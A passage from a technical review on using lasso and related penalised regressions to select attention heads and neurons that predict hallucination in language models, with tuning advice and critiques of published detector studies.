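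C = 1 can be a very weak penalty, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of 2,000 answers are hallucinated and a head is unrelated to hallucination. Its gⱼ still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√2,000, or about 0.011. Taken one at a time, about 96% of such heads would have a |gⱼ| above 0.0005, the λ that C = 1 implies. Among 1,000 independent ones, the largest |gⱼ| would typically be about 0.038, and excluding that head takes a C of about 0.013. A joint fit would keep fewer unrelated heads, but a search for C on data of this size should still extend far below 1.

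The setting names can also be confusing. glmnet, an R package based on work by Friedman and colleagues, averages the loss, so its λ is already a penalty per answer. Its alpha sets the mix of L1 and squared penalties, whereas scikit-learn uses alpha for 1/C from version 1.10. By default, scikit-learn applies a purely squared penalty, which keeps every head, so in recent versions the analyst has to set l1_ratio to 1 to get the lasso.

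glmnet standardises the features by default, whereas scikit-learn leaves this to the user. Because glmnet returns the coefficients on the original scale, an analyst who wants to rank heads should first multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation.

The intercept b also needs checking, because scikit-learn's liblinear solver treats it as the coefficient of an artificial feature and penalises it. If 12% of answers are hallucinated, the right intercept for a model with no heads is log(0.12/0.88), about −2. The penalty pulls it towards zero, which raises the predicted probabilities. If the features aren't centred, the fit may then keep a head whose value hardly varies, because that head can make up for the shrunken intercept. scikit-learn's saga solver also fits L1 models and doesn't penalise the intercept, but it converges quickly only when the features have similar scales.

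### Rules for choosing λ

Analysts usually choose the penalty, λ, by cross-validation. They split the answers into, say, five folds, fit the regression at each λ on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. There are several rules for choosing λ from these scores, and the invented figures below show how much their choices can differ for a model with 1,000 heads that normally answers 70% of questions correctly.

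| λ | Heads kept | Cross-validated AUROC | Model's accuracy with those heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.70 |
| 0.040 | 15 | 0.822 | 0.70 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 0.834 | 0.66 |
| 0.015 | 110 | 0.841 | 0.52 |
| 0.008 | 260 | 0.843 | 0.20 |
| 0.004 | 450 | 0.836 | 0.03 |

Choosing the penalty with the best cross-validated AUROC gives 260 heads. This rule tends to produce long lists because AUROC is often almost flat near its peak. Here, 220 additional heads raise it by only 0.009. Shrinkage also contributes, because a weaker penalty shrinks the useful heads' coefficients less, and the improvement can outweigh the harm from letting in some useless heads. The rule favours prediction, so it suits an analyst who wants a detector and doesn't mind how many heads it uses.

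The one-standard-error rule takes the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. If the standard error at the peak is 0.010, any AUROC of at least 0.833 qualifies, and the rule selects 40 heads. This gives a shorter list but slightly worse prediction. The list isn't always much shorter. In a glmnet documentation example with 20 features, the rule nearly doubled λ, from 0.076 to 0.145, but reduced the number of features kept only from nine to eight. Another drawback is that the rule tends to give a shorter list for a small dataset, because the standard error is larger, even if just as many heads matter.

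Another approach is to subtract an amount from a model's performance score for each feature it keeps. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of score in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* to find neurons associated with invented references. Their score was the AUROC on validation data minus a penalty based on the proportion of neurons with non-zero coefficients. They preferred AUROC to accuracy because it depends less on the threshold for calling an answer hallucinated.

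The number of heads selected depends on the weight given to sparsity. In the table, subtracting 0.05 times the share of heads kept selects 110 heads, while subtracting the full share selects 15. A weight that works for heads won't work for neurons, because a hundred extra features are 10% of 1,000 heads but less than 0.01% of the 1.77 million neurons that Chen and colleagues searched.

Gao and colleagues chose the C that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the language model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They argue that too small a C misses neurons that drive hallucination, while too large a C includes neurons that the model needs for language in general. With AUROC in place of the classifier's accuracy, this rule selects 15 heads in the table, with a sum of 1.522 compared with 1.494 for 40 heads.

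This rule favours sets that the model can do without, which is useful for an analyst who plans to suppress them. It also favours components that do nothing, because switching them off leaves performance unchanged. If the analyst chose the set partly because suppressing it preserved performance on TriviaQA, then seeing the same result later on the same kind of questions is weak evidence that the set is specific to hallucination. The rule also takes a lot of compute, because the language model has to answer the questions again for every candidate C.

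The one-standard-error rule seems the most sensible default when someone will examine the list of heads by hand. It doesn't require the analyst to choose a weight or do extra runs of the language model. Whatever the rule, the analyst should choose it before seeing which heads it selects.

### Separate data for tuning and evaluation

The AUROC at the chosen λ is too optimistic, because the analyst chose that λ for its high score on the same folds, and part of that score may be due to chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.815. Estimates for neighbouring values of λ have similar errors, so tuning λ alone inflates the AUROC by less. Trying several features, token ranges or layers as well inflates it further.

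Binkowski and colleagues, for example, tried nine values for another setting, the number of sink scores to keep per head, and report the cross-validated AUROC at the best one. They don't describe a separate split for choosing it. This probably inflates the AUROC only slightly, but their lead over the next-best detector was also small, often about 1%.

Nested cross-validation separates choosing the penalty λ from evaluating the model. The outer loop holds out each fold in turn. An inner cross-validation on the remaining folds chooses λ, and the analyst then refits the model on those folds with that λ and scores it once on the held-out fold. Every step that learns from the data belongs inside the outer loop, including standardising and any feature selection.

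Each outer fold may yield a different λ and a different list of heads, so the average AUROC measures how well the whole procedure predicts, rather than how well any single list does.

A single held-out test set is simpler than nested cross-validation but wastes data. With 400 test answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is twice the difference in AUROC between the 40-head and 260-head fits in the table. Nested cross-validation tests on all 2,000 answers and reduces the standard error to roughly 0.01.

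### Cut-offs after fitting

The simplest cut-off selects every head with a non-zero coefficient. Some solvers return tiny values where the exact solution is zero, so the analyst needs a tolerance. Binkowski and colleagues convert each coefficient to an odds ratio, exp(w), and keep the feature if the ratio differs from 1 by more than one millionth. This removes only these numerical errors, so a head that barely changes the prediction still counts as selected.

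A minimum coefficient size removes those heads too. With standardised features, a coefficient of 0.05 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of hallucination by about 1.05, holding the other heads fixed. An analyst might decide not to examine heads with smaller coefficients. But a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more, which makes the same minimum stricter.

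Keeping the top k heads by absolute coefficient fixes the length of the list, which helps when comparing models or designing an experiment with a set budget. The drawback is that the analyst chooses k. If the tenth and eleventh coefficients are 0.112 and 0.110, a top-ten list includes one head and excludes the other, even though the data don't support a distinction between them.

Another option is to keep only positive coefficients, which Chen and colleagues do because they want neurons that are more active when the model hallucinates. Gao and colleagues describe their cut-off as all non-zero coefficients in one part of the paper but as positive coefficients in the methods and the intervention. The difference matters for replication because an L1 fit can return many negative coefficients.

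The positive-only rule makes some sense for those studies because their feature measures how much a neuron contributes to its layer's output, so a positive coefficient identifies a neuron to suppress. Most attention features can't be interpreted this way. If a head's attention to the source text falls during hallucination, its coefficient is likely to be negative, and that head may be the most interesting one on the list. Binkowski and colleagues keep both signs, which is the better default for heads.

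Applying any cut-off stricter than "non-zero" changes the fitted classifier. The full model's AUROC may not hold for the trimmed list of heads, so the analyst needs to refit the model with only those heads on the training data and score it on held-out data. Preventing negative coefficients during the fit, which glmnet allows, also gives a different result from deleting them afterwards, because the remaining coefficients adjust during the fit.

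### What the sign of a coefficient means

A weight's sign depends first on the labels, and it reverses if a study predicts correct answers, as van Dijk's does. The text of Gao and colleagues' paper assigns 1 to hallucinated answers, but its equation assigns 1 to faithful ones. Someone who coded the labels from the equation and kept the positive weights would select the wrong neurons.

The sign also depends on which other heads are in the model. Suppose heads A and B are both more active on hallucinated answers. In a least-squares regression with standardised variables, their separate correlations with the label are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and their correlation with each other is 0.8. Without a penalty, the joint coefficients are

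w_A = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72

w_B = (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.28

B's coefficient is negative even though B is higher during hallucination, because B rises less than A's value would predict. The negative coefficient may correct for something unrelated to hallucination that affects both heads, such as answer length.

With a penalty of λ = 0.2, the lasso gives A a coefficient of 0.30 and drops B. Once λ falls below about 0.056, B enters with a negative coefficient, and at λ = 0.02 the coefficients are 0.62 for A and −0.18 for B. An analyst who keeps all non-zero coefficients would therefore include B only when λ is below about 0.056, and one who keeps only positive coefficients would never include it.

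Gao and colleagues interpret the weights of a linear model directly as each neuron's marginal contribution to the log-odds of hallucination, which is correct only with the other features held fixed and up to the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Because a weight doesn't measure a neuron's association with hallucination taken alone, it is useful to report each selected head's raw difference in means between hallucinated and correct answers beside its coefficient. If the two have opposite signs, the coefficient shouldn't be used to describe how the head behaves.

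### The elastic net

The elastic net mixes a squared penalty into the lasso, so that the fit is less likely to keep just one of several heads that carry nearly the same information. In the notation of Friedman and colleagues, the penalty is

λ Σⱼ [α |wⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) wⱼ²]

where α = 1 gives the lasso and α = 0 gives the purely squared penalty, known as ridge regression. In the simple least-squares case with uncorrelated features, the solution soft-thresholds each raw value by λα and then divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the raw values 0.50, 0.12 and −0.30 from the earlier example become 0.36, 0.02 and −0.18. All three survive, because only half of λ now acts as a threshold.

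The extreme case is two identical heads, each with a raw value of 0.50. At λ = 0.2, the lasso gives the pair a total coefficient of 0.30, but any split without a negative coefficient has the same loss, including 0.30 for one head and 0 for the other. The elastic net's squared term is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, so it gives each head 0.19. According to the glmnet documentation, α = 0.5 tends to keep or drop a correlated group as a whole, while an elastic net with α just below 1 behaves much like the lasso but is not erratic when correlations are extreme.

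An analyst can fix α in advance or compare a few values by cross-validation, using the same folds for each so that differences in the split don't affect the comparison. Chen and colleagues used an L1 share of 0.8. They fitted the model by gradient descent because there were so many neurons. After each step they soft-thresholded the coefficients, since plain gradient steps would rarely make a coefficient exactly zero.

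The elastic net identifies more of the heads that carry the signal than the lasso does, so its list is longer. It doesn't show which heads in a correlated group matter to the language model, and it reduces the instability that correlation causes but doesn't remove it.

### The group lasso

Some methods measure several features per head. With ten sink scores for each head, the ordinary lasso can keep a head's third-largest score and drop the other nine, which leaves it unclear whether that head is selected. The group lasso, which Friedman and colleagues list among the lasso's relatives, keeps or drops all of a head's features together. Its penalty is

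λ Σ_g √m_g × ‖w_g‖

where g runs over the heads, m_g is the number of features for head g, and ‖w_g‖ is the length of that head's coefficient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The length isn't itself squared, and this is what lets a whole group reach exactly zero. The factor √m_g offsets the advantage of heads with more features, whose vectors would be longer by chance. With one feature per head, the penalty reduces to the ordinary lasso.

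In the uncorrelated least-squares case, the group lasso shortens each head's vector of raw values by λ√m_g and drops the head if the vector is no longer than that. With λ = 0.2 and two features per head, this threshold is about 0.28. A head with raw values 0.40 and 0.12 has a vector of length 0.42, so the group lasso keeps both features, with coefficients of about 0.13 and 0.04. The lasso would keep only the first, at 0.20. A head with raw values 0.25 and 0.05 has a vector of length 0.25, so the group lasso drops it, although the lasso would keep its first feature at 0.05.

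The group lasso favours heads whose evidence is spread over several features, and it can miss a head with one informative feature among many useless ones. It also needs other software, because scikit-learn's logistic regression offers only L1, squared L2 and elastic-net penalties. If one feature per head predicts nearly as well, an ordinary lasso on those features is easier to explain.

### A recipe for 1,000 heads and 2,000 answers

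The steps below assume one feature per head, a label of 1 for hallucinated examples, and roughly equal classes. The aim is a short list of heads to study more closely.

1. Write down the rule for λ, the cut-off and the number of folds before fitting anything. A reasonable starting point is the one-standard-error rule on AUROC, with every non-zero coefficient counted as selected.
2. Divide the answers into five outer folds of 400, with all answers to a question in the same fold and a similar hallucination rate in each. Every outer training set then has 1,600 answers for 1,000 heads, which is still too few to do without the penalty.
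3. Divide each outer training set into five inner folds, which leaves 1,280 answers for each inner fit. Compute the means and standard deviations from the answers used in that fit only.
4. Compute λ_max and fit the path at about 100 values below it. In scikit-learn, convert each λ with C = 1/(nλ), using the n of that fit. A λ of 0.025 corresponds to a C of 0.031 with 1,280 answers, 0.025 with 1,600 and 0.020 with 2,000.
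5. Add answer length as an unpenalised column, which glmnet allows through a penalty factor of zero. Score a model with length alone for comparison.
6. Choose λ from the inner folds, refit on the 1,600 answers, and score the 400 that the outer loop set aside. Then refit a logistic regression with little or no penalty on the selected heads and length, again using only the 1,600, and score that too. The second score shows how well the short list predicts without the L1 shrinkage.
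7. Average the scores over the five outer folds, and record how many heads each fold selected.
8. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 2 to 7 at least 20 times. Also count how many heads survive with shuffled labels at the λ chosen for the real data. At λ = 0.025, about 25 of 1,000 unrelated heads would pass the threshold by chance if tested one at a time, so a real list of 40 could contain many false entries.
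9. Run the inner procedure once on all 2,000 answers to get the final λ and the final list. Report the AUROC from step 7 as the performance of the procedure, and don't score the final list on the answers that produced it.
10. For each selected head, report its layer and number, its standardised coefficient and its plain difference in means. Give λ, C, n, the solver and the cut-off as well.

If the shuffled fits keep nearly as many heads as the real one, a stronger penalty or more answers may help. If a long list predicts much better than any short one, the signal is probably spread over many heads, and the analyst should report that instead of trimming the list until the signal looks localised.

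## What published studies selected among attention heads

Both Van Dijk and Binkowski et al. fitted L1-penalised regressions to the attention of individual heads. Other researchers score each head separately and keep the best-scoring ones. Comparing the two approaches helps show how much the list of heads depends on the selection method.

### An L1 probe on attention divergence

Van Dijk measured attention divergence in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, GSM8K and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from supplied documents, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Every regression used C = 1 and five-fold cross-validation.

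The lowest and highest AUROCs were both on GSM8K, at 0.77 for Llama and 0.95 for Qwen. The models differed less on the other datasets, with values of 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.835 to 0.846 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. Llama and Mistral have identical AUROC, accuracy and calibration error on TriviaQA, including all the standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

The TruthfulQA result is the least secure. Van Dijk gives the sample as 216 questions in one place and 272 per run in another, and both are far below Llama's 672 heads. The AUROC comes from held-out questions, so having more heads than questions doesn't directly inflate it. But with so few questions, many different sets of heads could fit about equally well. The divergence could also predict wrong answers by tracking prompt length. It tends to rise with length, and multiple-choice questions with more options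 have longer prompts and are harder to guess. Van Dijk checked prompt length only on TriviaQA, which has no answer options.

Van Dijk doesn't say how many heads each regression kept. The appendix lists 32 heads for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 19 for Mistral, nearly all selected in at least six of ten repeated runs. With C = 1 and about 1,600 training answers, the penalty is probably too weak to cut 672 heads to a dozen per dataset, so the lists seem to reflect some further cut-off.

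Few heads recur across datasets. In Llama, head (13, 18) was selected for TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, (21, 2) for GSM8K and HotpotQA, and (8, 14) for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. These three are about 0.5% of the model's heads. No head in any model was selected for all four datasets, and only Mistral's (31, 2) was selected for three. Van Dijk concludes that the signal isn't concentrated in a single universal "hallucination" head.

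The 0.5% figure understates the overlap because most of the heads in its denominator are not on any dataset's list. Nine of the 71 listed heads appear on more than one list, whereas about one would if each list were a random draw from the model's heads. The datasets therefore seem to share some signal, even though most of the listed heads are specific to one dataset.

No (layer, head) pair appears for all three models either, but this comparison is uninformative because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head (14, 10) is on both Llama's and Mistral's lists, for example, but the two heads have no special relation. Relative depth is a fairer comparison. Van Dijk divides each network into equal thirds and finds 53.5% of Llama's selected heads in the middle third, 46.3% of Mistral's and 35.9% of Qwen's, where an even spread would give 33.3%. The concentration in middle layers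 is clear in Llama, moderate in Mistral and almost absent in Qwen, whose last third has the same share as its middle third.

Van Dijk removed the top five, ten, 20 and 50 heads in turn from Llama's regression on TriviaQA. AUROC was 0.858 before any removal, 0.857 without the top five, 0.853 without the top ten, 0.862 without the top 20 and 0.872 without the top 50. These removals, which Van Dijk calls an ablation, only deleted columns from the classifier's data. The language model still ran with all its heads and gave the same answers, so the test can't show whether the top 50 influence what the model writes.

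Removing a third of the layers from the classifier's inputs had similarly small effects. AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.849 without the early layers and to 0.844 without the middle ones, and rose to 0.862 without the late ones. All these changes are smaller than the difference between the 0.858 baseline and the 0.835 reported in the main results for the same model and dataset. The rise to 0.872 may only mean that a classifier with fewer columns overfitted less. Van Dijk doesn't report results for a classifier restricted to the top 50 heads, which would show whether those heads are sufficient on their own.

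### Sink scores: few features, possibly many heads

Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe, their sink-score detector, with six other attention-based detectors on four models and seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, and its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 across all 28.

The main detector behind those results isn't sparse, because it uses scikit-learn's default squared penalty, which keeps every head. In half of the combinations, it performed best with 100 sink scores per head, or 67,200 features for Llama-3.2-3B, although it usually performed nearly as well with far fewer.

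To find out which features mattered, Binkowski and colleagues fitted a separate L1 model with C = 0.75 and ten sink scores per head. Across two language models and four datasets, it kept between 1% and 4% of the features. For Llama-3.2-3B, with 6,720 features, it kept 38 on GSM8K, 58 on TruthfulQA, 204 on NQ-Open and 228 on UMWP, another set of mathematics problems. For Mistral-Nemo, with 12,800 features, it kept 82, 110, 510 and 177 on the same datasets, in that order. They describe the sparse model's performance as comparable to the full model's but don't give its AUROC.

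A small share of features can involve a large share of heads. Each head has ten features, so the 204 features kept on NQ-Open could come from as few as 21 of Llama's 672 heads (3%) or as many as 204 (30%). For Mistral-Nemo on the same dataset, the 510 features kept could come from anywhere between 51 and 510 of the model's 1,280 heads.

If the 204 features were scattered at random, they would come from about 178 heads. The true number could be lower if a few heads supply most of the signal. But the lasso tends to keep only one of several similar features, and a head's ten scores may well be similar, which would spread the selection over more heads. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the probe relies on a small subset of heads and layers, but they can't establish this by counting features. They would need to count the distinct heads or use a group lasso.

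With a fixed C, an L1 fit tends to keep fewer features on smaller datasets, and the counts also fit this pattern. In both models, the fit kept the fewest features on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the two datasets with fewer than 1,400 answers.

Part of the sparsity could also come from the scale of the features. Binkowski and colleagues describe no standardising step, and within most heads all but a few sink scores are close to zero. This could explain how a C of 0.75, which would be a weak penalty on standardised features, removed at least 96% of the columns.

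Binkowski and colleagues summed the absolute coefficients in each layer and found the largest totals in the middle and final layers. The largest sink in a head is almost always in the prompt, usually the marker that opens the sequence. The lower a sink ranks, the more often it is in the answer, especially on GSM8K. Detection improved most as the number of sink scores per head rose from two to five, so the useful information isn't confined to the opening marker.

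Neither L1 study claims that its selected heads cause hallucination. Van Dijk describes the result as a predictive signal that doesn't establish causation. Binkowski and colleagues call sink scores correlational and suggest ablating heads as a next step.

### Ranking heads one at a time

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) selects at most ten heads without fitting a regression. Its detector, TOHA, checks answers based on a supplied text. For each head, TOHA connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, using the strongest attention links available. A link with attention weight a has length 1 − a, and the feature is the total length of the links divided by the number of answer tokens. A high value means the head's attention connects the answer only weakly to the prompt.

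Bazarova and colleagues score each head by the mean of this feature on hallucinated answers minus its mean on faithful ones. They rank the heads by this score on a small labelled set, average the feature over the top N heads for each N from one to ten, and keep the N with the best AUROC on that set. Performance held up fairly well with only 50 labelled answers. Across five models and six datasets, AUROC on separate test answers ranged from 0.56 to 0.96.

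Bazarova and colleagues found that the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from faithful answers well on all three datasets they compared. Even a single head was enough for strong detection.

Many of the heads that TOHA often selects are among their model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and, when there is none, tends to attend to the first token. Bazarova and colleagues saw this attention to the first token more often in hallucinated answers. This is probably because the head has nothing to copy when an answer contains content that isn't in the source.

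Researchers tested the link between copying and hallucination detection by averaging the four strongest copying heads, which requires no hallucination labels. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B, almost the same as the 0.90 from heads selected with labels. For Mistral-7B it gave 0.77, compared with 0.89 from heads selected with labels, so copying explains only part of the signal in that model.

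Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, RAUQ, also chooses heads without labels. In each layer of the middle third of the network, it selects the head that puts the highest average weight on the immediately preceding token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 13 heads, one from each of layers 10 to 22. RAUQ repeats the selection for every answer, but it usually selects the same heads within a task, and the heads selected for translation and question answering largely overlap.

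This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule doesn't take into account whether answers are correct. On almost any text, it will select a head that normally attends to the previous token. Better support comes from a check by Vazhentsev and colleagues, in which average performance stayed about the same when they instead used a small validation set to choose one head per layer.

The main measure is how much average answer quality improves when the detector rejects the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means the detector does no better than random rejection. Adding RAUQ's head selection to an older attention-based detector raised its mean score from 0.101 to 0.144. The full RAUQ method, which also uses the model's token probabilities and carries uncertainty forward from token to token, scored 0.413. Most of RAUQ's advantage over the older detector therefore comes from parts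 of the method other than head selection.

A fixed cut-off can make a list of heads look more definite than it is. In *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on each head's output in a vision-language model. They kept the 58 heads whose classifiers had an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. The 58 scores ranged only from 0.501 to 0.537, and a cut-off of 0.51 would have kept 35 heads.

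Their averaged predictions reduced hallucination when the system replaced suspect answers with "I don't know". On single-turn questions, wrong answers fell from 73.5% to 4.6%, but correct answers also fell, from 20.7% to 8.1%. The system filtered finished answers, so it didn't change how any head worked.

### How many heads a detector needs

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) varied the number of heads they used. Their features describe how each head attends to a supplied passage, such as the total attention weight it puts on that passage. They selected heads in several ways, including a lasso, and fitted a logistic regression to the selected heads' features. They trained each classifier on either question answering or summarisation and tested it on both.

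The best results usually came from using about half the heads or more, but 10–20% was sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, a lasso trained on question answering kept 19.2% of the heads, about 197 of 1,024. On a different question-answering dataset, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.844 for all heads. On two summarisation datasets, it scored 0.685 and 0.708, slightly below the 0.687 and 0.720 for all heads.

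Results for Gemma-2-9B were more mixed. With training on summaries, using 10% of the heads instead of all of them raised AUROC on two question-answering datasets, from 0.697 to 0.749 and from 0.572 to 0.625, but lowered it on other summaries from 0.662 to 0.617. Matys and colleagues compared the selection methods by their scores on the test sets, so some of the best methods' advantage is probably luck.

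They also report strong correlations among the heads. On most datasets, most heads put more attention on the passage in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones, and on some datasets nearly all did. If most heads shift in the same direction, the shift will be visible in many subsets of them.

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of head matters. They trained a classifier on each head's output at the last token of the prompt, chose the best head in every layer, and averaged over all the layers. Replacing the best heads with one random head per layer lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 across three models and three benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, AUROC was 0.839 with the best heads, 0.833 with random heads and 0.820 with the worst.

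Guo and colleagues found that heads in the same layer make similar predictions, with an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent signals among the heads in a layer, was 3.5 for the 28 heads per layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 5.7 for the 32 heads per layer of Llama-2-7B.

These figures are averages over 28 or 32 layers, so they smooth out differences in how well individual heads perform alone. In the benchmarks compared here, the task is to judge whether a statement in the prompt is true, so the result may not hold for answers that the model writes itself. A classifier trained on a head's full output can use almost any information about truthfulness in it, whereas a single attention number may vary more from head to head.

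### Where the results agree and differ

The studies use different datasets, labels and measures, so the last column of the table can't rank the methods.

| Study | Feature | Heads used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Dijk | Divergence of attention from uniform | L1 selection, number not reported | AUROC 0.77–0.95 |
| Binkowski and colleagues, main detector | Up to 100 sink scores per head | All | AUROC 0.76–0.90 |
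| Binkowski and colleagues, L1 model | Ten sink scores per head | 21–204 of 672 (Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open) | No separate AUROC |
| Bazarova and colleagues | Looseness of the answer's links to the prompt | 1–10 | AUROC 0.56–0.96 |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Attention to the previous token | One per layer, middle third | Mean rejection score 0.413 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Nakamizo and colleagues | Classifier on head output | 58 | Wrong answers cut from 73.5% to 4.6% |
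| Matys and colleagues | Attention to the supplied passage | 10–97% | AUROC 0.58–0.86 |
| Guo and colleagues | Classifier on head output | One per layer, all layers | AUROC 0.71–0.99 |

Middle layers do well in most of these studies. The results from van Dijk and from Binkowski and colleagues fit this pattern, and 52 of the 58 heads that Nakamizo and colleagues kept are in layers 12 to 20. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that a middle range of layers performed consistently well. But Guo and colleagues got better results from averaging all layers than from either half of the network, and the stronger half varied between models. Middle layers are a sensible place to look first, but the evidence doesn't justify excluding the other layers from the regression.

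The evidence that heads are redundant is stronger, because it comes from different tests on different features. Van Dijk deleted the top heads from a classifier, Guo and colleagues swapped the best heads for random ones, and Matys and colleagues observed the correlations directly. The architecture makes some redundancy likely, since all the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream. Classifiers that Guo and colleagues trained on the residual stream did about as well as classifiers trained on selected heads on two benchmarks, and slightly better on a third.

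Bazarova and colleagues found a few heads that mattered across datasets, whereas van Dijk found little overlap between datasets. This is partly because Bazarova and colleagues used only tasks that give the model a text, while van Dijk's four datasets mix recall, reading and arithmetic.

The selection method probably also contributes to the differences between selections. Ranking heads separately gives high scores to all the heads that share a signal, but an L1 regression may keep only one of them, and a different one on each dataset. Low overlap between L1 selections is therefore weak evidence that the informative heads differ between datasets.

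The number of heads needed seems to depend on the feature. TOHA's feature closely matches what a copying head does, which may be why one to ten heads are enough. A broad measure such as total attention to the passage changes a little in many heads, and a classifier performs better when it combines them. The heads that a sparse regression selects therefore depend on the feature as well as on the model and dataset.

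Among these studies, only Matys and colleagues compared a lasso with other ways of selecting from the same head features. The lasso gave the best overall test results in two of 32 combinations of model, feature and training task. They didn't tune the selection methods, so the lasso might have done better with a different penalty. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect a lasso to detect hallucinations better than a simple ranking of heads.

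## The same method applied to neurons

Researchers have tested the L1 method more thoroughly on neurons than on attention heads, and several groups have followed the regression by intervening on the model as it runs. Their results indicate what to expect from heads, although the statistical problem is much harder for neurons.

### More features than answers

For each token, a layer's feed-forward network computes an activation for every neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's output vector, and adds up the results:

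layer output = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j, which changes from token to token, and dⱼ is its output vector, which is fixed after training. A neuron therefore always writes along the same line in the residual stream, and only the amount and sign vary.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). A sample of 2,000 answers therefore provides about two answers per head, but only one for every 229 neurons. If each neuron were tested separately, about 11,600 unrelated neurons would pass the λ = 0.025 threshold by chance, compared with about 25 of 1,000 heads. A joint fit keeps far fewer, but it selects them from thousands of neurons that seem to predict about equally well in the sample.

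### CETT, a neuron's share of its layer's output

The usual head feature in the observational design is some summary of attention weights, which neurons don't have. Gao and colleagues instead use the size of what a neuron adds, relative to the size of the whole layer's output. For neuron j at token t, the measure is

CETTⱼ,ₜ = ‖zⱼ,ₜ dⱼ‖ / ‖Σₖ zₖ,ₜ dₖ‖

where the double bars give the length of a vector. A large activation on a neuron with a short output vector has little effect on the residual stream, and CETT takes that into account.

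The name comes from a quantity that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) used in *ReLU² Wins* to study how many neurons a model could skip to save computation. Their "cumulative errors of tail truncation" is the length of the weak neurons' combined output, divided by the length of the layer's output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a value of about 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues kept the name but applied the ratio to one neuron at a time.

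CETT is only loosely a share, because the values in a layer don't add up to one. If a layer had two neurons, with outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), the total would have length 5 and the neurons would have CETT values of 0.6 and 0.8. If their outputs were (3, 0) and (−2, 0), they would largely cancel, leaving a total of length 1 and CETT values of 3 and 2. A neuron's CETT can therefore rise because other neurons' outputs shrink or cancel. The measure also discards the sign of the activation, so a neuron that pushes in opposite directions on two answers can have the same value on both.

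The extra computation may not improve detection. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared CETT with a simpler activation value on medical questions, using three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. The two features' AUROCs were usually within 0.003 of each other. But their top 50 neurons had only one to four in common, depending on the model, so an analyst would have reported almost entirely different neurons with each feature.

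### How Gao and colleagues selected H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues call the neurons they selected "H-Neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Questions that the model declined to answer didn't count as wrong. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

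Each response supplies two rows of data, one with every neuron's average CETT over the answer tokens and one with the averages over the remaining tokens. According to the paper's text, only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses get the label 1. All other tokens, including the answer tokens of correct responses, get 0. Gao and colleagues chose this scheme to exclude neurons that are active for any factual claim or for general features of the text.

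The labelling may not fully achieve this. With one response per question there would be 4,000 rows, of which 1,000 have the label 1, and all of those come from answer tokens. A neuron that is active on every answer token, true or false, and silent elsewhere contains no information about truth. It would still separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83, because it ranks the 2,000 rows of other tokens below the positive ones. The L1 fit is therefore likely to give such a neuron a positive coefficient. Gao and colleagues test the classifier on answer tokens only, so these neurons wouldn't inflate the reported accuracy, but they could be on the list of H-Neurons.

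The printed formula gives the label 1 to faithful answers, and one sentence in the methods even describes the aim as finding neurons that are more active on faithful outputs. But the rest of the paper, including the probability formula and the interventions, makes sense only if 1 means hallucinated, so the printed formula is probably a slip.

The regression kept between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons, well below the 0.1% in the paper's headline claim. That is about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 35 in Gemma-3-4B and 160 in Mistral-7B. These counts depend on C, which Gao and colleagues chose partly by how well the model performed on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

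### Accuracy against random neurons

For the test, Gao and colleagues sampled one response per question and balanced the classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the random-neuron baseline in brackets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist.

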